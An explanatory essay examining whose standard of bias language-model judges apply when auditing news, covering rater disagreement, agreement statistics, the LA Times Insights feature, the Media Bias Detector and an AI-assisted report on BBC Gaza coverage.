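# Whose standard of bias a language model applies when it audits human writing

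## What it means to call a text biased, and how a model is asked to decide

A bias audit is a systematic check of texts for slant, unfairness or ideological content. Slant is a tendency to favour one side of a dispute through selection, wording or tone. Researchers have run such checks by hand for decades, mostly on news. Newspapers, campaigners, universities and governments now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do some or all of the reading. The model gives each text a label or a score. Whether the reader is a person or a model, judging a passage biased or neutral requires a reference standard to compare it with, which may be a group of people, a rule or a body of other writing. Auditors do not always state which standard they use.

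In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), a study of ways to help readers notice loaded wording, three researchers marked the biased words in a set of news statements. One passage said that past trends and a "curdling economy" pointed to historic losses for the Democrats, then continued, "Team Blue made a risky bet on abortion rights." All three researchers marked "Team Blue made a risky bet" as biased, but "curdling" was not among the words they marked unanimously.

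Other auditors could defend different verdicts on the same words. A fact-checker would ask whether the party campaigned on abortion rights and whether forecasters expected it to lose, and would pass the sentence if both were true. A Democrat might resent "risky" and a Republican might resent the lack of any objection to the policy itself, so an auditor looking for the midpoint between them might judge the sentence balanced. The gambling metaphor might look ordinary next to other outlets' reports from the same week, but it would break a house rule against judgemental language in the reporter's own voice. An editor at a wire agency would strike out "Team Blue", though subscribers to a chatty politics newsletter would not notice it.

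Statisticians use the word more strictly. For them, bias is the gap between what a procedure reports on average and the true value of the thing it measures:

bias = average estimate − true value

A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams heavy has a bias of 20 grams, which anyone can confirm with a certified weight. News has no known true value to check against, as Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Media Bias Detector*, an account of their public tool for comparing news outlets. They add that readers who find an article biased are usually treating their own opinion as the true value. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, call measuring news against an objective truth "perhaps impossible". Opinion writing is even harder to measure this way, since its writers mean to take a side. An auditor therefore has to use some other standard in place of a true value.

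### Five candidate standards

The least contentious substitute is a set of facts established independently of the text, which the author and auditors who disagree can all look up. But these facts settle little. In *NewsBench*, a benchmark for grading news answers written by AI systems, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) have fact-checkers mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it, and true otherwise, even when there is legitimate disagreement. That rule is sensible for fact-checking, but it does not resolve the disputes that give rise to most accusations of bias. A writer can also mislead by choosing among true statements, which is one reason to score neutrality separately from accuracy, as NewsBench does. Accuracy can also conflict with balance. Budak and colleagues observe that on some issues the evidence may favour one party, in which case even-handed coverage gives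 readers a poor picture.

An auditor can instead measure bias from a midpoint between partisans, so that neither camp sets the zero point, but there are many possible midpoints. Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, counted how often US news outlets and members of Congress cited the same think tanks and policy groups, and took the average member of Congress as the centre. They found a strong liberal bias, with every outlet they examined except Fox News' *Special Report* and the *Washington Times* to the left of centre. Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *Balanced US Press*, compared newspapers' positions on ballot propositions with citizens' votes, and took the median voter in each state as the centre. They found that newspapers were balanced on average, though to the left of that voter on many social issues and to the right on many economic ones. The two studies counted different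 things, so the choice of centre does not explain the whole difference. Still, on any single scale, moving the zero point from the average legislator to the median voter changes every outlet's score even though the newspapers are the same. A political centre also drifts over time, and it does not account for people who belong to neither camp.

Wang and colleagues compare outlets with one another, which avoids the search for a centre. The auditor collects coverage of the same events and reports which outlets gave each subject more space, and in what tone. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this works well. Left-leaning US outlets presented the Respect for Marriage Act as a historic win for LGBTQ+ rights and stressed its bipartisan support, while right-leaning outlets wrote about judicial overreach and possible constitutional challenges.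 Either version can be written without a false sentence, and a reader of only one would have trouble seeing what it left out. But comparison cannot reveal a habit that all the outlets share. Budak and colleagues found that 13 of their 15 outlets portrayed both parties negatively on average, and in a comparison among those 13, that negativity would look normal.

A written policy gives an accused author something to read and argue from. Newspapers have style guides, Wikipedia has its neutrality rule, and the NewsBench team drew up editorial guidelines from interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. But these policies also depend on the judgement of the people who draft them. Under the NewsBench guidelines, raters should flag a cited outlet as state-controlled when state control compromises its editorial independence. The guidelines list RT, Xinhua and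 Al Jazeera as examples, and exempt the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle as state-funded but independent. Many people in Doha, where Al Jazeera is based, would draw that line elsewhere. A written policy is valuable because it lets people see where the line is, but it doesn't show that the line is in the right place.

The last option is to use the norms of a particular community, usually the author's intended readers. Its strength is that members know what their own phrases mean. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), eight raters labelled each statement, and they disagreed most about statements whose meaning seemed to depend on who was speaking and what they were replying to. Insiders can often supply that context, but they are also the least likely to notice a slant they all share, and the auditor still has to decide who counts as an insider.

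### How human raters disagree

Several of these standards rely on human readers, and readers with a stake in a dispute tend to see coverage of it as hostile to their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the classic demonstration, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news, six segments about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut. Beforehand, 68 students had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. Afterwards, everyone rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

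| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel judged favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel judged unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The reference counts are surprising because the two camps differed over what the programmes contained, not only over whether it was fair. They also differed over fairness itself, since the gap in ratings survived when Vallone and colleagues statistically held the perceived content constant. Ignorance does not explain the disagreement, because within each camp the students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side.

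Vallone and colleagues advised against treating the neutral students' 3.8 as the correct rating. American opinion at large favoured Israel, so self-described neutrals might lean that way without realising, and the better-informed neutrals gave ratings midway between the two camps. The researchers wrote that they had "no measure of objective truth or fairness". They also reported that in pilot studies after the 1980 presidential election, when few participants still had strong feelings about Carter or Reagan, partisans showed no general tendency to see coverage as hostile. Dozens of later studies have found a moderate hostile media effect, which is larger among people who care more about the topic.

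The largest of these annotation projects suggests that raters' political allegiance may hardly matter on routine news. Budak and colleagues recruited 749 US crowd workers, screened them with a test of political knowledge, and had them rate 10,502 political articles that fifteen outlets published in 2013. Workers used five-point scales to rate whether each article was generally positive, neutral or negative toward members of the Democratic Party and, separately, toward members of the Republican Party. The researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 (left-leaning) to +1 (right-leaning). Two workers rated each article, one who saw the outlet's name and one who saw only the title and text. Their labels agreed 81% of the time, and the ratings were uncorrelated with the workers' stated party. The outlets were also closer together than their reputations suggest, with the *New York Times*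 at −0.05 and Fox News at 0.11.

Chang (2024), in *EVINCE*, selected stories about political scandals, which provoke stronger feelings, from the same collection. In his tables of 31 articles, Democratic and Republican raters differed by about one step on the scale, for instance "weak negative" against "neutral". Each party's raters judged coverage of their own party's scandals to be more negative than the other party's raters did, which is the hostile media pattern again. Both findings can hold, because scandals make up a small share of political news and most raters judged most of the other articles neutral, so a gap confined to scandals might not show in the overall correlation. Chang's evidence is thin, though, because he chose the 31 articles as representative, and with two ratings per article, each party's rating of a story appears to come from one person. The global-warming study gives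 a firmer estimate of a small effect. Republicans in that study were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to label a typical opinion as agreeing that warming is a serious concern.

Training and discussion can reduce the problem without removing it. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), pairs of annotators read three articles on each of 100 events, without knowing which outlets published them. When an article merely reported a policy they disliked, such as a politician's support for an anti-abortion law, some annotators marked the report as negative bias. Each pair then discussed their differences and settled on a joint label. The joint label is probably better than either original, but it still depends on what two people agreed on.

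### From prompt to verdict

A judge model is a language model that scores or labels texts instead of writing them. The auditor sends it a text and a prompt, the written instructions for the task. The prompt usually contains a rubric, which gives the criteria and the scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the model grades one text alone, say from 1 to 10, often after writing out its reasoning. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts. In reference-guided scoring, it compares the text with a model answer supplied by the auditor, which suits factual questions better than questions of slant. The auditor then adds up the labels across many texts, and the public normally sees the combined results rather than the individual labels, such as the percentage of texts labelled biased or which of two outlets is further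 left.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, ran an audit with all of these parts. It covered 1,394 politicians with articles in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Grok itself, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek served as judges and rated each article. The prompt defined neutrality in eight clauses adapted from Wikipedia's policy, including giving significant viewpoints their fair proportion, avoiding judgemental language and not stating seriously contested assertions as facts. Each judge chose one of five labels, from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor", and explained the choice. The researchers coded the labels from −2 to +2, averaged their absolute values for each encyclopedia, and used regression to relate the ratings to human experts' scores for the ideology of each politician's party.

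All four judges found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, Grok by the smallest margin, but they differed widely on how much bias there was. Under the same definition, DeepSeek labelled 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude labelled 25%. A newspaper reporting only the percentage would have had a different story depending on which company's model it used, though any of the four would have given it the same ranking.

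Vlahos and colleagues also deleted the definition from the prompt and reran 100 article pairs. The exact label stayed the same in 86.25% of cases, and its direction stayed the same in 93.8%. They take this as a sign that using Wikipedia's definition had not biased the comparison in Wikipedia's favor, which seems fair. But if removing the definition changes so little, the judges were probably applying a notion of neutrality they already had, and the definition described that standard more than it set it.

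That notion can come from the training data, the huge collection of text from which a model learns, among other things, which phrasings people tend to call slanted. It can also come from later tuning, when developers adjust how the model answers. Anthropic, for instance, has trained Claude to be "politically even-handed", which requires some view of what even-handedness is. Kennedy and colleagues note that the makers of many commercial models disclose neither their data nor their tuning methods, so an outsider can rarely trace a verdict back to either. (Whether a model's political leanings affect its verdicts is a separate question, and one for experiment.)

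The auditor adds to the standard through the prompt, by choosing the definition of bias, the available labels and the number of steps on the scale. Worked examples also add to it. If the prompt shows "Team Blue" as a case of bias, the model can copy the judgment of whoever picked that example. Cut-offs affect the ratings too. The researchers who marked up the "Team Blue" passage rated a statement as highly biased when more than 30% of its words, excluding common ones such as "the", were marked as biased. With a 40% cut-off, some statements could have moved down a class even if everyone had read them the same way.

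Choosing whose labels count as correct can introduce a standard even at the checking stage. The NewsBench team compared its judge's output with expert labels, found the differences, had an AI coding agent propose changes to the judge's instructions, and repeated the process until performance levelled off or reached a set threshold. This fitted the judge to those experts, so the same method would have produced a different judge with a different panel.

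### What agreement can show

Auditors usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. The raw percentage flatters it, because two raters who both say "neutral" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Agreement statistics correct for this. Suppose a person and a judge model each label 100 sentences:

| | Person: biased | Person: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: biased | 12 | 8 | 20 |
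| Judge: neutral | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 sentences. Each says "biased" 20% of the time, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the pair achieves:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person labels 80 of 100 sentences neutral, a judge that labels all 100 neutral would match the person on 80 of them but have a kappa of 0. This correction for chance matters for the test in which Vlahos and colleagues deleted the definition, because a judge that labels 86.9% of articles neutral, as DeepSeek did, would repeat its own label about three times in four even if it assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many raters, and Krippendorff's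 alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales.

People often disagree about whether news is biased. For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) had ten crowd workers judge each of 1,700 news sentences as biased or impartial, after instructions, examples and a control question. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21, and 149 sentences got no majority either way. Workers with similar politics agreed more, especially liberals, who outnumbered the rest. An auditor could therefore raise kappa by hiring only workers with similar politics. In the Beirut experiment, a panel of only pro-Israeli students would have tended to agree that the news was against Israel, while a panel of only pro-Arab students would have tended to agree that it favored Israel.

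Better instructions raise agreement too. When the NewsBench team refined its guidelines for classifying sources, alpha among its experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82. On fresh test data, the experts' alpha for the state-controlled flag was 0.69, and the AI judge matched their final labels with an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is best). This is good evidence that the judge applies the guideline as the experts do, but it doesn't show whether Al Jazeera belongs on the list.

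A judge model's consistency is only weak evidence that its judgments are right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Disagreement between models and people does not by itself show who is right. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that, of the models they tried, GPT agreed most overall with human labels of political slant, but systematic differences remained. Those differences could reflect the model's errors, the annotators' allegiances, or two defensible standards.

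Using several models does not solve this problem, because they may make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy. Chang, whose own system has two models debate until they converge, describes the extreme case, in which two models share the same wrong answer and so show no disagreement, though the error is as large as before.

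## Two tools that label news for readers: the Los Angeles Times and the Media Bias Detector

In December 2024 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the medical entrepreneur who owns the *Los Angeles Times*, announced a "bias meter" that would alert readers to the ideological tilt of the paper's content. He had recently stopped the editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and had suggested that the paper had become an "echo chamber" for the left. An estimated 20,000 subscribers cancelled because of the decision not to endorse, according to the paper's own article *Patrick Soon-Shiong's controversial shakeup at the L.A. Times* (2024). The meter never launched. Three months after the announcement, the paper introduced a different feature, Insights, which puts a political label on opinion pieces and offers readers opposing views.

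### Insights and the Klan column

*A letter to readers* (Soon-Shiong, 2025) introduced Insights on 3 March. The Los Angeles Times had decided to label anything written from a personal standpoint "Voices", including reviews and news commentary, and Insights appeared on some of these pieces but not on news reports. Readers who clicked the Insights button saw a rating on a five-step scale (Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right, Right), a summary of the article's argument and a section of "different views on the topic". Particle, a Bay Area AI company, generated the rating, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, supplied the summary and the different views. TheWrap reported in *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* that no editor or journalist reviewed the results before publication. The paper promised that reader feedback would make them more accurate over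 time.

Within a day the paper had removed Insights from one column. The column, by Gustavo Arellano, was about the 100th anniversary of Anaheim, California, expelling members of the Ku Klux Klan from its city council. The different views Insights had listed included a statement that local histories occasionally portray the Klan of the 1920s as an expression of "white Protestant culture" in a changing society, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Another note cited critics who thought that dwelling on the Klan distracted from the diverse city Anaheim has become. A *New York Times* reporter spotted the notes, and CNN concluded that the tool was offering "pro-KKK arguments".

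Arellano disagreed with the outrage. He pointed out that many news reports had left out the last four words of the disputed sentence. With them, the sentence criticises local histories for playing down the Klan, as his column did. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* describes a staff meeting in which Hector Becerra, the managing editor, also denied that the note defended the Klan, but said its backwards phrasing had led people to misread it. Their reading fits the grammar. The heading probably caused as much confusion as the phrasing, because readers expect a sentence under "different views" to contradict the column. This one agreed with it, which an editor could have quickly noticed.

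The newsroom union's main complaint was that no editor reviewed the text. In the L.A. Times Guild's *The Guild Eagle*, unit vice chair Matt Hamilton objected to the lack of human safeguards. Other critics accused Soon-Shiong of pushing the paper toward President Trump. He dismissed that charge in an interview quoted in the Dayton Daily News' *Don't like a columnist's opinion*, saying, "We've got to stop being so polarized." In that reply, he defended his motives but didn't explain why nobody should check the text before it appears under a columnist's name.

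The paper kept Insights after the episode. When Becerra told staff in April 2025, "Thank God there is no real bias meter", Insights was still running on other opinion pieces. In July 2026 the paper's page for the feature, *L.A. Times Insights*, still described it in the present tense.

### Where the labels put the centre

According to the same page, the tool identifies where an article's views "may fall on the political spectrum", but the page doesn't explain where the middle of that spectrum lies, so readers have to work it out from the labels. Insights marked Arellano's column "left", although its main argument was that a city should remember how it got rid of the Klan. Few American conservatives would object to that. The tool may have been responding to the subject, since writers on the left write about white supremacy more often. If so, readers can learn from the label who tends to raise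 the topic, but little about the view Arellano took.

NewsLab reported that Insights labelled Matt Lewis, a columnist who describes himself as a Reagan Republican, "center-left". As an opposing view, it gave the argument that limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions protect American workers. Lewis is on the right by the standards of Reagan's party. But the Republican president in 2025 had ordered limits on birthright citizenship, and by his party's standards that year, a conservative who objects to them can be left of centre without having changed his mind. Lewis was amused by the label and said he liked the feature, but that it would give readers who don't know him the wrong idea of who was writing.

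Michael Davis, a media researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), doubted that readers could use such a label even if it were accurate. He argued that centre-left readers would feel at home with an article labelled "Center Left", while the few others who had come to read it would be more likely to leave.

The opposing views raise a separate problem, because some articles have no serious opposition. A summary of the other side could help someone who has read only Lewis, since millions of Americans disagree about birthright citizenship. But hardly anyone argues that Anaheim should have kept its Klan councilmen. Insights was still required to list opposing views, so its output included one sentence that agreed with Arellano and another that changed the subject. A feature that supplies a counterargument to every column will sometimes present plainly unequal positions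 as equals, which media scholars call false balance and count as a form of bias.

Walfisz (2025), in *The end of the op-ed*, argued that instant rebuttals undermine opinion journalism, and noted that readers used to find the other side in a publication with a different slant. Paul Thornton, a former letters editor at the Los Angeles Times, recommended hiring more journalists. With either approach, the opposing view would come from a person who believed it, or at least chose to argue it, and Arellano could have argued back.

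### How the Media Bias Detector works

Wang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania took a more cautious approach with the Media Bias Detector, a public website for comparing outlets. It also labels articles, but readers mostly see the totals for each publisher. The site opened in June 2024 with ten publishers: the Associated Press, Breitbart, CNN, Fox News, the *Guardian*, HuffPost, the *New York Times*, *USA Today*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. The team added eleven more in May 2025.

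*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of the tool's process. Five times a day, software records every publisher's homepage and ranks the articles by prominence, based on their distance from the top of the page, the size of the headline and any pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then reads the top 20. It assigns each article a topic and subtopic, classifies it as report, analysis or opinion, and scores its political lean and tone. In 2024 the system collected more than 140,000 articles.

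Topic counts are meant to reveal selection, an outlet's choice of what to cover. In the eight days before the 2016 election, the *New York Times* ran ten front-page articles about Hillary Clinton's private email server. Even if every article was accurate and fair, the paper was still telling readers that this was the story that mattered. For 2024, Haider and colleagues found more than four times as many articles about the presidential horse race as about all policy topics combined. They don't claim to know the right ratio, but they point out that the count is hard to reconcile with newspapers' promises to inform voters about the issues.

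Lean and tone are meant to capture framing, which is how an outlet tells a story it has chosen to cover. For example, a reporter can describe the same economy by its high inflation or its low unemployment. The researchers define lean as how far an article, openly or implicitly, "aligns with the viewpoints, policies, or concerns of Republicans versus Democrats". GPT-4o writes a short analysis, then scores lean from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). It scores tone the same way, from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive). GPT-4o does not receive the publisher's name, which is a source cue (information about who wrote a text). The team publishes its prompts, so an editor who dislikes a score can at least read the prompt that produced it.

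Haider and colleagues decline to give articles or publishers a bias score because there is no agreed true value for news. They argue that people with opposite politics can agree that an article favours Democrats while disagreeing about whether it should. That is a good reason to measure lean, but their scale still needs a standard. They chose the current positions of two American parties, as represented in GPT-4o.

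When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its labels, it tied climate change and women's healthcare to Democrats, and immigration and crime to Republicans, regardless of what the article argued. An outlet's choice of topics can therefore affect its lean score. Suppose GPT-4o gives a neutral climate article −1 and a neutral business article 0. An outlet that publishes equal numbers of each will average −0.5, and one that publishes only business news will average 0, even though all their articles are neutral. Haider and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why the *Wall Street Journal*, which prints so much business news, was rated the most neutral of the ten outlets. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing outlets' labels on a single event, which avoids most of this problem.

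### What users made of it

Wang and colleagues asked 13 journalists and researchers in journalism, communications and political science to compare two publishers for ten minutes with any online tools they liked, then for ten minutes with the Detector. The eleven who finished both tasks found using the Detector slightly more work. Their ratings of the two methods differed noticeably on only one question, whether the method gave them useful numbers for comparing outlets. Several doubted that a language model could handle subjects such as child tax credits or international conflicts, and wanted to read the articles behind the labels. One kept checking the Detector's ratings against their own idea of where each outlet stood, which is a natural way to decide whether to trust a tool but favours tools that agree with the user.

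The researchers then surveyed 150 ordinary news readers, split almost evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Before using the site, those who knew the *Wall Street Journal* divided about equally over whether its economic coverage favoured Democrats, favoured Republicans or was neutral. Afterwards, 101 of the 150 chose neutral, which Wang and colleagues counted as correct because it matched the Detector's answer. The survey shows that people can read the dashboard and will adopt its answer, but not whether that answer is right. Respondents' broader views about media bias hardly changed.

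About half the readers (76) mostly trusted the labels, and another 52 trusted them somewhat. Learning that an AI had produced the labels made no difference to trust on average, but trust rose when the researchers added that people had validated them. One of the most common requests was for information about the political leanings of the team that built the site, which suggests that many readers understood that a tool's standard of bias can come from the people who build it.

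### Checking a label after seeing it

In the validation that reassured those readers, checkers read GPT-4o's answers and judged whether each was coherent and sound, rather than labeling the articles themselves. Wang and colleagues chose this method because, they argued, reasonable people often disagree about lean and tone, so a mismatch between a person's label and the model's would not prove the model wrong. The checkers were there to ensure that nothing on the site was plainly mistaken.

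For that job the method is sensible. But a high approval rate can coexist with wide disagreement, because it is much easier to get people to approve a score than to get them to choose the same one independently. For example, three careful checkers working alone might score an article −3, −1 and +1, yet all accept a −2 from GPT-4o as reasonable when it comes with a fluent explanation. Seeing the model's score first may also pull their own judgement towards it, a well-known effect called anchoring.

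It can also hide a small, steady error. Suppose GPT-4o scores every article one point closer to the Democrats than the same readers would on average. Each label would still look reasonable, so the checkers would pass them all. Random mistakes matter less once the site averages hundreds or thousands of articles, as Haider and colleagues note, but a constant shift doesn't average out, so every publisher's score would be off by the full point.

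The team has since run the stricter test. Haider and colleagues had three doctoral students in communication score 50 articles themselves, then compared the students' scores with one another and with GPT-4o's. Other annotators labelled topics and individual sentences.

| Label | Statistic | Between people | Between GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article lean | Pearson's r | 0.76 | 0.80 |
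| Article tone | Pearson's r | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Report, analysis or opinion | Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Article topic | Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sentence tone | Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another, which is much better evidence than the checkers' approval. It was also consistent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times on 50 articles. The lean score was identical every time for 35 articles and rarely moved by more than a point for the rest.

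The test still can't rule out the constant shift. Pearson's r measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so if GPT-4o moved every article two points towards the Democrats, r would stay the same, provided no score ran off the end of the scale. The Detector's average lean for each publisher also lines up almost perfectly with the scores that Budak and colleagues got from crowd workers reading 2013 articles (R² = 0.976). That strongly supports the order of the outlets and the relative gaps between them but, for the same reason, doesn't show where zero belongs. The test's estimates are also imprecise because it used only 50 articles, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o's agreement on lean runs from 0.68 to 0.89.

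### Television news on a scale from 0 to 100

The position of the midpoint matters more in a study of American television that shares an author with the Detector. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, examined 408,464 episodes broadcast by six stations between January 2013 and March 2025. They cut the transcripts into segments of about 800 words and asked GPT-4o to score a sample of them on a scale from 0 (strong bias towards liberal viewpoints) to 100 (strong bias towards conservative ones), with 50 as neutral. The prompt defined none of these terms, so the model had to use its own idea of liberal, conservative and neutral. Because scoring all 3.5 million segments with GPT-4o would have cost too much, the researchers trained a smaller neural network to imitate its scores and used that for the rest.

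Three research assistants independently scored 250 segments. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.88 between two assistants and 0.87 between GPT-4o and an assistant. The difference was not statistically significant. Unlike Pearson's r, weighted kappa falls when one rater's scores are all shifted in one direction, so GPT-4o and the assistants seem to have put neutral in roughly the same place.

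Both kappas are higher than they would be on an ordinary evening's television. The researchers picked segments from across the whole range of scores, with about as many extreme ones as moderate ones, and raters find it easier to agree when the differences are large. Suppose two raters each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the segments' underlying scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is about 29, and the correlation between the raters is

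29² / (29² + 10²) ≈ 0.89

If the underlying scores cluster more tightly, with a standard deviation of 10, the same raters making the same errors would produce ratings that correlate at only 0.5. Comparing 0.87 with 0.88 is still fair because both figures come from the same segments, but neither figure measures how well anyone could rank two broadcasts that are both near the middle.

Dutta and colleagues' main conclusion is that Fox News is substantially more partisan than its liberal rivals. More than 90% of Fox episodes fell outside the neutral band from 40 to 60, compared with about 55% for MSNBC and 30% for CNN. This conclusion depends on where the midpoint is set. From 2017 to 2020, MSNBC's median averaged 34.3 and Fox's 74.9, which put MSNBC 15.7 points from the midpoint of 50 and Fox 24.9. If the midpoint were 54.6, the two would be equally far from it. Other findings don't depend on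 the midpoint, such as Fox's move to the right after 2016 while MSNBC and CNN moved to the left.

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may lean liberal and that their research assistants might lean the same way, which would make the good agreement between them misleading. So they repeated the analysis on a random subset with Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok, the last of which earlier work had found to be conservative. These models used the scale differently and showed different leanings, but the asymmetry appeared with all four, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's product. A conservative critic could still reply that all five models learned their idea of neutral from much the same journalism, so the check doesn't settle where the centre of American politics is.

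### What a two-party scale leaves out

A score of 50 can mean several things, as the study's own figures show. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o mark whether each segment contained any of eight features, such as criticism of Republicans, support for Democratic views or inflammatory language. They then used regression to find how many points each feature added to the partisanship score or took away. Together the eight explained 73% of the variation. A segment with none of them gets a predicted score of 50.4. So does a weather forecast, whose only feature is a focus on fact-based reporting, because that feature barely moves the score. The coefficients also give a prediction for a segment that attacks both parties, blames both and does it in inflammatory language:

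50.4 + 8.6 − 8.2 + 6.8 − 9.1 + 1.2 = 49.7

So a furious denunciation of the whole political class gets the same score as a weather report. A viewer could tell the two apart, as could anyone auditing the channel for hostility to politicians. The eight separate features also distinguish them, which is a good reason to publish the features alongside the single number.

The scale is equally uninformative about positions that the parties share. If Republicans and Democrats agree on a trade deal or a war, a report that adopts their view without question leans towards neither party, just like a report that gives opponents equal space. A socialist or libertarian who rejects both parties can be placed on the scale only as a mixture of the two. The Detector now also covers the BBC, the *Financial Times* and Reuters, along with the *Guardian*, so it can score a London reporter's story about British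 hospitals on a scale from Democratic to Republican.

Neither project can catch false balance in a single article, because a neutral score for such an article would be accurate. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this and warn readers not to equate "neutral" with "unbiased."

### Outlet ratings that AI companies license

Both Pennsylvania projects score individual texts. Commercial services such as AllSides, Ad Fontes and NewsGuard rate whole outlets, which is cheaper and easier to build into other products. NewsGuard, which the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, mainly rates reliability. Its staff give each news site up to 100 points on nine criteria, including whether it corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and discloses who owns it. The company licenses these ratings to technology firms, including Microsoft, and offers them to AI developers as a way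 to steer chatbots towards reliable sources. A model that relies on these ratings already has NewsGuard's standard built in when someone asks it to judge an article.

American conservatives have attacked the arrangement as a way of suppressing right-wing media. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, accusing their companies of taking part in a censorship cartel and asking about their dealings with NewsGuard. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, that it applies them equally to every site, and that some conservative outlets score higher than comparable liberal ones. It also contacts publishers for comment before marking them down.

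Comparing the average scores of left-wing and right-wing sites can't settle this dispute. If conservative sites score lower on average, the graders may be slanted, or those sites may publish more errors and correct fewer of them. To find out which, someone has to check the individual decisions. A publisher that NewsGuard has marked down can do this, because it knows which criteria it failed and can dispute the examples. Someone who asks a chatbot for the news usually doesn't know that a rating influenced which outlets the chatbot drew on.

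## The Asserson report: ChatGPT as a witness on the BBC's coverage of Gaza

The Media Bias Detector avoids calling any outlet biased. But in September 2024, a team led by Trevor Asserson, a British-Israeli lawyer, argued that the BBC's coverage of the war in Gaza had been heavily biased against Israel. Part of their evidence came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they had used to label BBC articles by the side each one evoked sympathy for.

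Asserson launched the project, and his new organization, the Campaign for Media Standards, published the report. He has campaigned on the subject since 2000, when he founded a group called BBCWatch. He told Globes, in *Study calls out BBC for anti-Israel bias* (2024), that about 20 lawyers and 20 data analysts had taken part, mostly unpaid, at an estimated cost of £500,000, and that one businessman had covered expenses. Williamson (2025) reports in *BBC Gives Israeli Deaths 33 Times More Coverage, New Study Reveals* that an anonymous Israeli businessman living in London partly funded the project. All the lawyers and data scientists had personal ties to Israel, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *BBC's reporting at whim of individual journalists*.

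The team examined about nine million words that the BBC published or broadcast between 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack that began the war, and 7 February 2024. PPC Land's *Report finds significant bias in BBC's coverage of Israel-Hamas war* lists 1,529 web articles in English, 579 in Arabic, 287 television broadcasts, 73 radio programmes and 33 podcast episodes.

The Asserson report uses the BBC's own Editorial Guidelines as its standard. These require "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Caabu (2025), a British group that promotes understanding of the Arab world, quotes a passage under which the BBC should ensure that "the existence of a range of views is appropriately reflected". Asserson's lawyers picked out the main rules for news and devised a test for each. For example, the BBC should tell audiences when its reporters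 work under restrictions, so the lawyers looked for warnings that Hamas controls what journalists in Gaza can report, and found almost none.

### Breaches, word counts and sympathy scores

The *Sunday Telegraph* ran the story under a headline about 1,500 breaches of the guidelines. The team's exact count was 1,553, on matters such as impartiality, accuracy and the public interest, according to The Jerusalem Post's *BBC breaches its own editorial guidelines 1,500 times over Israel-Hamas war*. A Jewish Chronicle editorial, *BBC should commission its own independent inquiry*, praised the report for using AI to compare the BBC's output with its guidelines. But Asserson insists that his team never asked GPT-4 to detect bias, so the lawyers both alleged the breaches and decided whether they had occurred. By contrast, Ofcom, the British media regulator, investigated a single BBC documentary, found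 that it had failed to disclose that its narrator's father held a post in Gaza's Hamas-run administration, published its reasons and ordered the BBC to broadcast the finding.

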